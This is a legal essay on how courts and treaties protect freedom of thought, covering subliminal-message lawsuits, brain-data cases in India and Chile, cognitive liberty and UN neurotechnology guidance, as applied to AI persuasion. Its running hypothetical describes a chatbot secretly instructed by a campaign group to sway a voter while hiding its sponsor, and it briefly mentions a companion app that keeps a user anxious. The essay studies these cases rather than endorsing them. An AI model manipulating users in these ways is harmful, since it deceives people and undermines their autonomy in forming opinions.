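The US Constitution does not mention freedom of thought. In *Mapping and Implementing Legal Protection of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, the introduction to a 2025 Cambridge handbook, O'Callaghan and Shiner report that American courts treat it as a value underlying other rights, above all First Amendment freedom of speech. Three cases show how this applies to attempts to influence people's minds.

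In *Jones v. Opelika* (1942), the US Supreme Court upheld local taxes on selling books and pamphlets, which Jehovah's Witnesses had refused to pay. "Freedom to think is absolute of its own nature," Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent, because even the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the mind's inward workings. Murphy called the freedom absolute because he thought nobody could take it away, which is a factual claim, not a legal prohibition. His sentence therefore gives weak support to advocates of the right, who often quote only its first half. O'Callaghan and Shiner cite an earlier version of the idea from an English judge, who reputedly said in 1477 that a man's thought cannot be tried, "for the Devil knows not the thought of man".

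In his next sentence, Murphy defended persuaders, arguing that a mind is of no missionary value unless it can communicate its message to others. As in *Kokkinakis*, a judge praised inner freedom to protect people trying to change others' beliefs. A year later the Supreme Court reversed itself and ruled for the Witnesses.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film in his bedroom and arrested him for possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that giving government "the power to control men's minds" was contrary to the country's constitutional heritage. Georgia had argued that it was protecting the individual's mind from the effects of obscenity. Marshall replied that the state seemed to be claiming a right to control the moral content of a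 person's thoughts.

His reply is a problem for anyone who wants the state to protect people from manipulative material, because Georgia justified its law the same way. But Stanley had chosen his films and knew what they were, whereas the sugar-tax voter did not know what kind of conversation she was having. A law that required the campaign group to identify itself would give her that information and leave her free to go on talking. The Supreme Court also limited *Stanley* in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), where it let states punish the private possession of child sexual abuse images because the aim was to protect the children, not to regulate the viewer's mind.

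American judges also protect speech because it contributes to thought. In a 2002 ruling that Shaheed quotes, the US Supreme Court called speech "the beginning of thought". Shaheed pairs it with a remark by Canada's Supreme Court that many thoughts take shape only when people express them. He warns that giving expression the same absolute protection as thought could stretch the right too far. Even without absolute protection for expression, the American reasoning helps persuaders, because it treats their words as part of the listener's freedom to think.

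*Rennie v. Klein* (1978) concerned forced medication, which changes a mind much more directly than persuasion does. John Rennie, a patient in a New Jersey psychiatric hospital, sued to stop doctors from giving him antipsychotic drugs against his will. The federal trial judge held that the constitutional right to privacy protects a person's mental processes from government interference. But he found no First Amendment violation, because he considered the drugs' dulling effect temporary. He also held that the right to refuse the drugs was not absolute. It gave way in emergencies, and in other cases he weighed the danger to others, the patient's capacity to decide, the available alternatives and the risk of lasting side effects. On appeal, higher courts based the right on bodily liberty instead of privacy and ended up leaving the decision largely to doctors' professional judgment.

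If a state hospital may sometimes change a patient's thinking by injection, an American claimant will struggle to argue that changing it through conversation is always forbidden. *Rennie* was also a case against the state. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so someone manipulated by a private company needs a different kind of claim.

### Judas Priest and the hidden "do it"

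On 23 December 1985, Raymond Belknap, aged 18, and James Vance, aged 20, spent the day drinking beer and smoking marijuana in Nevada, then shot themselves. Belknap died, and Vance survived with severe injuries but died three years later. According to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), Vance wrote to Belknap's mother that alcohol and heavy metal music, such as that of the British band Judas Priest, had left them "mesmerized". The families sued the band and its record company, CBS, in 1986.

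In the Nevada suit over a Judas Priest album, the families' lawyers at first relied on lyrics that anyone could hear. Then a California appeal court ruled, in a similar suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", that the First Amendment protected such lyrics. The Nevada lawyers hired six heavy metal fans to decipher the whole album, and the families now claimed that it contained subliminal messages. They said the words "do it" were hidden in the song "Better By You, Better Than Me", and that other songs contained phrases recorded backwards. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reports that their witness Wilson Bryan Key, an author who had popularised the idea that hidden messages have an almost hypnotic power, interpreted the repeated "do it" as encouraging suicide.

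The band denied planting any message but argued that the First Amendment would protect one anyway, according to University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?* In 1989 the trial judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, rejected that argument in an order that Silverglate (1990) quotes at length in *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment*. Whitehead considered the three usual justifications for free speech: that truth wins out in a marketplace of ideas, that democracy needs debate, and that people develop by expressing themselves. He reasoned that all three assume an open exchange of ideas. Subliminal messages do not give the listener an idea to assess and are meant "to influence and manipulate the behavior of the listener without his knowledge", so he called them the antithesis of those theories. He also regarded them as an invasion of the listener's privacy.

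The order is the nearest precedent for hidden influence by a private party. Whitehead held that influence that bypasses a person's judgment loses the protection speech normally has, which allowed an ordinary product liability claim to go to trial. He did not hold that the band had violated a right to freedom of thought.

Whitehead heard the case without a jury in the summer of 1990 and ruled for the band and CBS that August. He accepted that listeners could perceive something like "do it" on the record, but found that it was an accidental combination of the singer's breath and another sound. The families had not proved that anyone put it there on purpose or that it caused the shootings. The research before him did not establish that subliminal stimuli could cause conduct of that magnitude, and he found that other factors in the young men's lives explained their conduct.

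The families' lawyers therefore won on the law but lost on intention and causation. A claim about a chatbot would raise the same two questions. Intention would be much easier to prove, because there is a written record of the campaign group's instructions to the sugar-tax chatbot and of everything the voter read. Causation would remain hard to prove, because she might have come to support the tax anyway. Another difficulty is that product liability law compensates people for physical harm, and her injury would be a changed opinion.

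Whitehead's reasoning has critics. Silverglate argued that almost all communication has a subliminal part, including tone of voice, posture, innuendo and music, so a court could not separate prohibited subliminal influence from ordinary expression. A test based on how speech affects the listener would discourage speech, because speakers can't know that effect in advance. There was also little evidence that subliminal messages worked. No independent evidence supported the 1957 claim that started the panic, which was that flashing messages during a film had increased sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn. Bills in Congress to restrict the technique died in committee.

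Silverglate is right that audiences absorb a great deal without noticing, but this doesn't show that the law can't draw a line. Hiding a command on purpose is different from happening to have a warm voice, and judges decide questions of intention all the time. His point about unpredictable effects is also weaker when a persuader measures them. A company that tests thousands of messages to see which ones change people's minds knows a good deal about the likely effect of the next one.

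A year later, the US District Court for the Middle District of Georgia followed Whitehead's approach in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), another suit over "Suicide Solution". The judge said that a subliminal message would deserve "little, if any," First Amendment protection, and compared it to misleading advertising. But the parents' own expert examined the master tapes and found no subliminal message, only words that were audible but hard to make out. The judge held that these words were not subliminal, because a subliminal message "sneaks into the brain" while the listener is unaware of hearing anything. Someone who hears a garbled phrase will consciously try to make sense of it, which he compared to spotting shapes in clouds. He gave judgment for Osbourne without a trial.

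*Waller* draws the line at conscious perception of the message. The judge quoted a popular book on the subject, which said that people can evaluate, criticise and reject whatever they consciously perceive. Under that test, the sugar-tax chatbot's messages are protected because the voter read and understood them all, even though the sponsor and the purpose of the conversation were hidden from her. Her lawyer would do better to quote Whitehead's phrase about manipulating people "without [their] knowledge", which could cover a person who hears the message but doesn't know that someone is trying to influence her. That reading would extend his order well beyond its facts, and a Nevada trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

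The judge in *Waller* also found that the song was not incitement, one of the few kinds of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, because nothing suggested that Osbourne had directed it at any particular person or group or intended it to cause suicides. Personalized persuasion is designed to target a particular person, but this difference would help only a claimant whom a chatbot had urged towards imminent illegal conduct. It would not help someone urged to support a tax, which is lawful.

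American courts now face similar claims about AI. A mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide, relying largely on product liability, as the Nevada families had. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her suit proceed without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### Brain tests in India and a headset in Chile

Two widely cited rulings on the mind concern access to its contents, not their alteration. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court considered police use of lie detectors, narcoanalysis and a brain test on suspects and witnesses. In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects a drug that lowers inhibitions before an interview. The brain test records electrical responses to words or images connected with a crime.

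The court held that nobody may impose these tests on a person without consent, because doing so breaches the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty, which the judges read as including mental privacy. They reasoned that a person must be free to choose between speaking and staying silent. Narcoanalysis alters a person's mental state for an hour or so, but the police used it to get information, not to change anyone's opinion, and the court treated extracting that information as the wrong. In June 2025 the same court applied *Selvi* in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*, overturning a lower court's order that had accepted a police plan to conduct narcoanalysis on all the accused.

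In Chile's *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023), a former senator brought a case against the American maker of a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, who had campaigned for constitutional protection of brain data, had bought one of the headsets. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He also objected that the company kept data for research after users closed their accounts. The Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device. It relied on privacy and on mental integrity, whose protection Chile had strengthened in a 2021 constitutional amendment on neurotechnology.

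Emotiv had recorded Girardi's brain activity but had not tried to change what he thought. The ruling therefore provides no test for manipulation, although it shows that a court can enforce a right to mental integrity directly against a private business. The ruling would also be of limited help to the sugar-tax voter, because the chatbot learned about her from what she typed, not from her brain activity.

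### How rarely freedom of thought decides a case

The handbook that O'Callaghan and Shiner edited is the first large international survey of the right. In it, legal scholars report on eighteen countries and three regional human rights treaties. The table shows how the editors grouped the countries, some of which belong in more than one row.

| Position in national law | Countries |
|---|---|
| The constitution or legislation names freedom of thought | Japan, Türkiye, Kenya, Canada; Zambia and Mauritius, as part of freedom of conscience |
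| The courts have recognised it as a distinct right | Colombia |
| It applies through human rights treaties | Chile, among others |
| It is an underlying value | India, United States, United Kingdom |
| Other rights protect its core | Germany, South Africa, France, Chile, India, United States |
| Neither the right nor an adequate substitute exists | China, Vietnam, Malaysia |

Formal recognition of the right to freedom of thought has led to very little case law. Only the courts of Japan and Colombia have given the right specific content. The handbook chapter *The right to freedom of thought in France* (M. L. Paris, 2025) finds that the right seldom influences a legal dispute on its own there, despite the country's long philosophical tradition on the subject. The constitutions of Zambia and Mauritius forbid anyone to "hinder" a person's freedom of thought, which seems to set a low threshold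 for a claim, but both make the right qualified and allow a person to consent to the hindrance.

Japan's Supreme Court has identified four violations of freedom of thought, each involving compulsion or prohibition: compelling someone to hold a thought, prohibiting a thought, forcing someone to confess to one, and compelling someone such as a teacher to indoctrinate others with one-sided ideas. The handbook also reports that the Japanese right does not cover everything that goes on in a person's mind. The sugar-tax voter, whom nobody compelled to do anything, would have little basis for a claim in Japan.

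The Colombian Constitutional Court has gone furthest, saying that neither the state nor third parties may discover a person's thoughts without consent, coerce a person to think in a certain way, or "interfere with an individual's cognitive processes". This wording covers private persuaders and does not require force, so it could apply to the campaign group. However, it comes from a 2022 judgment that decriminalised abortion up to the twenty-fourth week of pregnancy, which involved no allegation of manipulation. The judges did not have to say how interfering with cognitive processes differs from ordinary argument, which is also meant to affect how someone thinks.

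*How does the law protect our thoughts?* (O'Callaghan and Shiner, 2025) combines the national findings into a list of what the right prohibits at a minimum. The list includes compelled thoughts and indoctrination, punishment for thoughts, forced disclosure, unduly intrusive investigation, and "impermissible manipulation of one's thoughts". Support for these items varies widely. The ban on compelled thoughts matches the Japanese case law. The wording on manipulation comes from the handbook's Canadian chapter, which reports little relevant case law and only a "nascent recognition" of the idea. German courts have ruled against indoctrination and brainwashing, but the editors call those extreme forms of altering someone's thoughts. As with Shaheed's "impermissible alteration", no court in the survey has supplied a test for what is impermissible.

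## Which mental states does the right cover, and does cognitive liberty add anything?

A court cannot decide whether someone has improperly altered a thought until it knows what counts as a thought. Because the right is absolute, a court that defines "thought" broadly cannot excuse an interference because it is trivial or useful. If a taste for cola counts as a thought, soft drink advertisers can defend their advertisements only by arguing that they do not interfere with the right. But a right that covers only creeds does not protect people from attempts to influence how they vote.

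The sugar-tax chatbot affected several kinds of mental state in twenty minutes. It stirred the voter's worry about her father's diabetes, may have spoiled her taste for soft drinks, and changed her opinion of the tax, which may change her vote. It did not change her religion or philosophy of life, if she has one.

### Narrow and broad definitions of thought

Scientists have no agreed definition of thought that a court could adopt. According to Shaheed, neuroscientists agree that thoughts arise when billions of nerve cells fire together, but on little else. Some distinguish thought from emotion by which part of the brain is mainly active, while others consider the parts too interconnected to separate the two this way.

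Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, gave Shaheed's consultation a narrow definition of a thought as a product of cognition with "rich" or "substantive" content. She ranks emotions, inclinations and preferences as "lower" products. Under this definition, the right would not cover a taste for cola or a bad mood, but it would presumably cover a reasoned view on taxation. The narrow definition is attractive because courts can more easily enforce a right without exceptions if it covers less.

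Critics reject the separation. They argue that emotion is integral to thinking because it inclines a mind to think one thing rather than another. Shaheed cites Spinoza for this view. The German legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz also favours broad protection. In *My Mind Is Mine!?* (2013), he argued that the law should recognise people's sovereignty over their own minds, which would cover moods and unconscious processes as well as reasoned conclusions.

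The critics have a point about psychology, but the narrow definition excludes fewer cases than they suggest. The chatbot used the voter's worry to change her opinion, and the opinion has substantive content even if the worry does not, so she could complain under Farahany's definition too. The choice of definition matters when only a feeling or preference changes. A companion app that keeps a lonely man anxious so that he won't log off may not change any of his opinions, and only a broad definition would cover him.

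It is also unclear whether the right covers unconscious processes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast thinking, which is automatic and largely unconscious, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and takes effort. If only slow thinking counted, the right would not apply to persuasion that works through habit and intuition, which is the influence people find hardest to notice. Even conscious thinking is not fully under a person's control, because people often can't stop a thought once it has begun. Some of the experts Shaheed cites conclude that freedom of thought cannot mean control over one's own thoughts, and define it instead as the autonomy to develop thoughts without impermissible influence. Under this definition, whether the right is violated depends less on what counts as thought and mainly on which influences are impermissible.

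The drafting history does not settle which mental states the right covers. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024), in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, recounts that a UN sub-commission on the press wanted to group freedom of thought with opinion and expression, because its members saw thought as a matter of communication. Lebanon then proposed a version of the article on religion that left thought out. The Soviet delegate objected that science "had a right to protection on the same terms as religion", Cassin agreed, and thought was restored to the article. The delegates were arguing about the whole worldviews of believers, atheists and scientists, so their debate gives little guidance on moods or shopping preferences. Yildirim-Vranckaert concludes that courts cannot learn from the preparatory papers how to apply the right to modern manipulation.

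### The European threshold for beliefs

The European Court of Human Rights has a narrower test than Farahany's. The test comes from a case about corporal punishment in Scottish state schools, where teachers in the 1970s could strike pupils on the palm with a leather strap. Two mothers, Grace Campbell and Jane Cosans, objected on behalf of their sons. They relied on Article 2 of Protocol No. 1 to the ECHR, which requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education. The British government replied that views on school discipline were not philosophical convictions.

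In *Campbell and Cosans v. United Kingdom* (1982), the Court ruled for the mothers. It held that a "conviction" is more than an opinion or idea of the kind Article 10 protects. It considered convictions closer to "beliefs" under Article 9, and described them as views that reach a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". The mothers' views met this standard because they concerned a weighty aspect of human life, the integrity of the person.

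The judges were interpreting the word "convictions" in a different provision, and did not say that a thought must be cogent or cohesive. But the Court later used the test for Article 9, and in *Eweida and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013) it applied the wording to the right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion" as a whole. If that wording is read literally, thought has no separate role. A half-formed doubt is not cogent, and most people's opinions on most subjects are not consistent enough to be cohesive.

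Firmly held views can also fail the test. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), a woman dying of motor neurone disease wanted an assurance that the state would not prosecute her husband for helping her to die. The Court did not doubt that she firmly believed in assisted suicide, but held that not every opinion or conviction is a belief under Article 9. In *Vavřička and Others v. Czech Republic* (2021), it reached the same conclusion about a father's objections to compulsory vaccination. An opinion about a tax on soft drinks would almost certainly fail too, given that these views did.

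The table shows how the three approaches would probably classify different states of the voter's mind.

| Mental state | Farahany's definition | A definition that includes emotion | The European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for cola | Outside | Inside, if it also covers preferences | Outside |
| Worry about her father's diabetes | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Her opinion of the tax | Inside | Inside | Outside |
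| Her decision how to vote | Inside, if she has reasons | Inside | Outside, unless it expresses a wider creed |
| A religious creed or committed pacifism | Inside | Inside | Inside |

### Rinaldi's case for protecting the process

Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues that the European approach protects the wrong stage of thinking. In practice, Article 9 covers settled religious and philosophical beliefs but leaves the conditions in which people form beliefs largely unprotected. Chatbots now shape opinions while people are still forming them, through long, adaptive, personal dialogue. Their influence is cumulative and often hard to see, because the setting appears neutral while the system steers the user's reasoning and attention.

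Rinaldi concludes that Article 9 should protect the integrity of the processes through which people form beliefs and political judgments, as well as the finished beliefs. Rinaldi also concludes that the freedom to hold opinions in Article 10 should protect the stage between private deliberation and outward expression.

The Court's religious cases give the proposal some support. A freedom to change one's religion is a freedom to go through a process, and in *Kokkinakis* the judges defended persuasion because people need it in order to change. Neringa Mockutė had attended her meditation centre for only about three months when she entered hospital, so her beliefs were hardly settled, but the Court still applied Article 9. The article also lists thought separately from conscience and religion, and the word "thought" would be redundant if the article protected only finished beliefs.

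But in all these cases, the process led towards or away from a recognised religion. The Court has not extended Article 9 to the forming of an everyday political opinion, and *Campbell and Cosans* weighs against doing so because it assigned opinions and ideas to Article 10. Rinaldi's use of Article 10 would fit that division but would not provide absolute protection, since the article's text allows restrictions on the freedom to hold opinions. The sugar-tax voter would therefore need the more ambitious claim about Article 9 to get absolute protection. Her case partly fits Rinaldi's description because the chatbot seemed neutral while it pursued a campaign's aim, but Rinaldi worries most about cumulative influence, and she had only a single conversation.

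Rinaldi's proposal improves on the present case law by bringing political opinions inside the right, but it also leaves open which interventions damage the "integrity" of a thought process. In the Moscow Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court refused to accept "mind control" as a ground for banning a community when nobody could define it or identify a victim. "Integrity" would raise the same questions, because every good argument also intervenes in the process by which someone reaches a political judgment.

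### Notebooks, phones and chatbots as part of thinking

Rinaldi treats the chatbot as an influence on deliberation. Other scholars, including the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones and the philosopher Joel Walmsley, argue that thinking extends into notebooks, devices and conversation. On that view, a chatbot could be part of the deliberation.

The idea comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents are among his beliefs. They set conditions so that the argument would not count every library as part of its readers' minds. Otto always has the notebook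 with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he put the information there because he had once accepted it.

Shaheed reports that a growing number of people want the law to take up the idea. They suggest that diaries, search histories and smartphone contents may be thoughts, not merely expressions of them. Studies have found that some people, including people with dementia, use phones or social media as a substitute for memory. But Shaheed warns that absolute protection for such material would cause complications, particularly in the justice system, and notes that the right to privacy already gives it qualified protection.

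Those complications are serious. Nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts, so if a suspect's chat history were part of his thinking, no judge could order its disclosure, even in a murder investigation. Changing a chatbot could also violate the right. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. If the model had been part of those users' minds, OpenAI would have removed part of their minds without their consent, and any company that updated a popular chatbot would do something similar.

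On this theory, if the sugar-tax chatbot was part of the voter's thinking, its arguments were to that extent her own, and she could not complain that they interfered with it. She could complain only about the campaign group, which interfered with her thinking by secretly instructing the chatbot, much as a stranger might write entries in Otto's notebook. That seems to be what was wrong with the arrangement. But her chatbot does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. She used it for only twenty minutes, and its arguments came from somebody else, whereas Otto wrote down what he had already accepted. An assistant that someone consults all day and never checks would come closer to meeting the conditions.

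A claimant doesn't need the theory, because interfering with a tool can change its user's thoughts, just as a false map changes a walker's beliefs about the route. A court could find that a hidden sponsor had affected the voter's thoughts without holding that the chatbot was one of those thoughts.

The idea of thinking through dialogue can also support an objection to protective measures. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that many people, including some neurodivergent users, use sustained dialogue with AI to think, learn and express themselves, and that companies, regulators and clinicians treat this as a mistake to correct. They accept that manufactured affection can harm children and people in crisis. But they argue that overruling how people interpret their own experience of a product, unlike warning them about it, infringes principles of cognitive liberty.

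### Cognitive liberty, from Sententia to Farahany

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to control one's own mind. Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire popularized the term in the early 2000s. Their Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California opposed both forced medication and punishing adults merely for using psychoactive drugs. In a 2004 paper, Sententia presented cognitive liberty as freedom of thought updated for a time when technology can monitor and manipulate the brain.

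Bublitz developed this into a legal concept in *My Mind Is Mine!?*. He argued that sovereignty over one's mind includes permission to use or refuse drugs and devices that enhance mental performance. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno placed cognitive liberty beside rights to mental privacy, mental integrity, and psychological continuity. The last would protect a person's identity from being altered without consent.

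Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) brought cognitive liberty to general readers and broadened the idea again. Sententia had wanted to update freedom of thought, but Farahany makes it one component of cognitive liberty, alongside mental privacy and self-determination. She would keep freedom of thought absolute but allow strong enough public interests to override mental privacy. This lets her define thought narrowly, because mental states outside that definition would still have some protection.

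Over these two decades, much of the discussion moved from the mind to the brain. The Geneva Academy (2026), an institute for humanitarian law and human rights, defines cognitive liberty as a right to mental autonomy and to self-determination over "one's neurological processes". The definition suits a paper on brain monitoring during interrogation, but it makes conversation seem a marginal case.

Cognitive liberty would add two things to freedom of thought. It would clearly include a freedom to alter one's own mind, and it would cover moods, attention and other states that a narrow definition of thought leaves out. Neither addition helps the sugar-tax voter much, since she did not set out to alter her mind and her main complaint is about an opinion. The first might matter more to people who want an AI to persuade them. A smoker who asks a chatbot to argue him out of the habit could invoke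 it against a law banning persuasive AI outright.

Mental integrity has a firmer legal basis. Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects everyone's physical and mental integrity, and the European Court of Human Rights protects psychological integrity as part of private life under Article 8 of the ECHR. An Australian Human Rights Commission paper in the Asia Pacific Forum's library describes mental integrity and mental privacy as partly protected by existing instruments. A claimant relying on mental integrity would not have to show that the affected state of mind was a "thought". Chile's Supreme Court has already enforced the right against a private company in *Girardi v. Emotiv*.

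Mental integrity probably does not cover persuasion by words, though. According to Ienca and Andorno, an action threatens it only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. A chatbot's text reaches the brain only through the eyes, and few people would call being persuaded to support a tax a psychological harm. A looser definition, such as significant interference with the mind without consent, could include conversation, but a court would then have to decide when a conversation interferes significantly. The right would also be qualified, since both Article 8 and the Charter's general limitations clause allow proportionate restrictions.

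### The objection that new rights are needless

Campaigners call these proposals "neurorights". *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (Genser, Herrmann and Yuste, 2022), a report for the Neurorights Foundation, argues that existing treaties leave people unprotected. One of the rights the foundation advocates is a right to free will, meaning control over one's decisions without hidden manipulation by neurotechnology. But the report defines neurotechnology as technology that directly records or modifies brain activity, so this right would not cover persuasion that uses only words.

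The legal scholars Timo Istace and Catherine Van de Heyning discuss the objection that such rights are needless. Its supporters say that freedom of thought, privacy and the ban on ill-treatment already cover the dangers, and that courts need to apply them. A long list of new rights could also make each one count for less. Governments might even infer from the new rights that the old ones do not cover the mind. Bublitz himself opposed adopting the Neurorights Foundation's list in *Novel Neurorights* (2022), and criticised both the multiplication of rights and the assumption that brain technology needs rights of its own.

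UN bodies lean the same way. In resolution 58/6, the UN Human Rights Council stressed the importance of applying the existing human rights framework to neurotechnology, but noted that regulation may be inadequate. The *Guiding principles for states on human rights* acknowledge that the meaning and limits of freedom of thought and mental integrity are unclear, and suggest that the Human Rights Committee or the UN's special rapporteurs clarify them, for instance by updating general comments. The Geneva Academy's *Research Brief Evaluates the Human Rights Implications of Neurotechnology* (2025) summarises Harper and Istace's audit of neurotechnology, which lists freedom of thought and mental integrity among six areas of human rights at risk.

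The best argument for a separate right to cognitive liberty is that lawyers have had freedom of thought since 1948 and have hardly used it, whereas a newly named right can prompt legislation and give judges something specific to enforce, as Chile's amendment did. This argument is persuasive for brain data, where the wrong is easy to describe. It is much weaker for verbal persuasion, because a right to cognitive liberty would face the same unanswered question about which influences are impermissible. Governments would also have to agree to the new right, and they could make it subject to limitations, whereas Article 18 of the ICCPR permits none on freedom of thought. The literature on cognitive liberty is more useful for interpreting the existing right, because a court that wanted to read "thought" broadly could draw on it without waiting for a new treaty.

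### What UNESCO and the Secretary-General recommend

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which does not bind states. Farahany helped lead the expert group that drafted it. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* describes it as the first international framework on the ethics of neurotechnology. A brochure from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions describes neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, from headbands that record electrical activity to implants that stimulate the brain.

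Much of UNESCO's Recommendation concerns access to the brain and consent to using devices. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the principle on freedom of thought gives people a free and informed choice about whether to use or undergo neurotechnology. Under the Recommendation, states should also prevent anyone from using neurotechnology for social control or to force people to conform, for example because of their political opinions.

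The Recommendation comes closest to AI persuasion in its consumer provisions, which address recommender systems, nudging and neuromarketing. Inside Privacy reads them as calling on states to prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and to restrict its use for nudging. A chatbot that chose its arguments by monitoring the reader's brain activity would raise this concern. The sugar-tax chatbot had only the voter's typed answers. Her lawyer could argue that the Recommendation covers these too, because it extends to non-neural data from which someone can infer mental states, and typed answers can reveal those. But the brochure's examples are all bodily measurements, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. Even on the lawyer's reading, the rules would restrict only how the campaign group used her data, and the group could still send the same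 arguments to everyone.

A report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres to the General Assembly, dated 27 August 2026, covers a narrower subject, neurotechnology in the justice system. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) sets out the main recommendations, which do not bind governments. States should prohibit compulsory brain-based lie detection, devices that claim to read thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation, which alters nervous system activity. They should exclude neural data from evidence if it was obtained in violation of freedom of thought or opinion. Any use of neurotechnology in justice settings should require free, informed and revocable consent, which courts should examine strictly because people in custody are under pressure.

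Ienca sees the report as going beyond the classic understanding of freedom of thought, according to InoSMI's *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article. The report widens the range of technologies and settings that UN officials discuss under that heading. But its core recommendations concern devices and brain data used by police, courts and prisons. A campaign group that talks to voters through a chatbot uses neither, so even full compliance with the recommendations would not stop it.

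Guterres also warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness" (quoted in Global Issues, *Could your brain data be used against you?*, 2026). An electrical recording needs interpretation before it reveals anything about a person's opinions. The voter typed her opinions to the chatbot in plain English, and the safeguards for neural data do not cover that text.

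## Where does persuasion become a violation?

People change each other's minds mostly by talking, so a right that covered only brain devices would not apply to most influence. But if freedom of thought also limits what people may say to each other, lawyers need a way to tell a violation from a good argument. Shaheed and several scholars have proposed tests for this, and all of these writers accept that most influence is lawful.

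### The exclusion of ordinary persuasion

A 1955 UN commentary on the draft ICCPR records that the ban on coercion "should not be construed as applying to moral or intellectual persuasion". According to Shaheed, the drafters of the Universal Declaration did not regard ordinary social influence as interference with thought either. ADF International, a Christian legal organisation, told his consultation that the right does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others", and nobody in the debate argues otherwise.

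The exclusion keeps a moving sermon or a useful health campaign outside the scope of the absolute right. In 1997, the legal scholar Malcolm Evans raised the worry that a broad reading of "thought" could lead Article 18 to prohibit advertising outright. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) points out that the article's drafters already had this worry.

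The scope of the exclusion is less clear. The commentary concerns the word "coercion" in Article 18(2), while the general right to freedom of thought in Article 18(1) may forbid other kinds of interference. "Moral or intellectual" persuasion also suggests appeals to conscience and to reason, but persuaders often use flattery, fear and sexual attraction, which are neither. Shaheed adds that the drafting records suggest the ban on coercion was meant to cover some forms of "psychological" influence. The drafting history therefore supports allowing persuasion by argument, but does not settle whether influence that uses neither threats nor reasons is allowed.

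### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Shaheed's report sorts impermissible alteration of thought into three kinds, starting with coercion. National definitions of coercion vary but generally require force, or a threat that makes the victim act against their will out of immediate and reasonable fear.

Coercion is fairly easy to recognise, but it doesn't reliably change what people think. John Locke argued in 1689 that outward force cannot make anyone believe anything. His critic Jonas Proast replied that force can at least make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Kang, who never converted, fits Locke's view. Coercion often changes only what people profess, so a persuader who wants to change their beliefs will usually need other methods.

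Modification means changing someone's thoughts by altering the chemistry or function of their brain. Doctors already do this with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, and with weak currents applied through the scalp. Shaheed also mentions optogenetics, which uses light to control individual neurons and might one day let someone alter or remove a memory. Some scholars would include forcing a person to take psychoactive drugs. Unlike a threat, modification works whether or not the victim knows about it. Whether it is lawful depends largely on consent, so a treatment such as deep brain stimulation may violate Article 18(1) if the patient did not agree to it.

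Manipulation is the hardest kind to define. In Shaheed's account, modification bypasses a person's psychological processes, whereas manipulation engages and controls them. But all persuasion engages psychological processes, so the definition depends on what "control" means. Some of the scholars he cites describe manipulation as interfering with a person's understanding in a way that produces biased beliefs, and others stress that the manipulator exploits an imbalance of power. Neither description excludes ordinary influence, since a newspaper columnist may leave readers with a biased picture of a strike, and a teacher has power over her pupils.

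### Bublitz's distinction between direct and indirect influence

In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz (2020) argues that the law should distinguish interventions by how they reach the mind. Direct interventions, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, act on the brain biologically. Indirect interventions, such as speech, text and images, are stimuli that people perceive and process psychologically.

Arguments and drugs both change the brain, since every change of mind has some physical basis, but they differ in the chance they give a person to resist. A woman who hears an argument for a new road can compare it with what she knows, notice a gap in it and reject it. If someone secretly drugs her to make her more agreeable, she has no comparable chance. Bublitz's distinction between direct and indirect influence rests on this difference, not on the idea that indirect influence is more natural. Writers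 on the subject therefore often describe it as a distinction between influences that pass through a person's reasoning and influences that bypass it.

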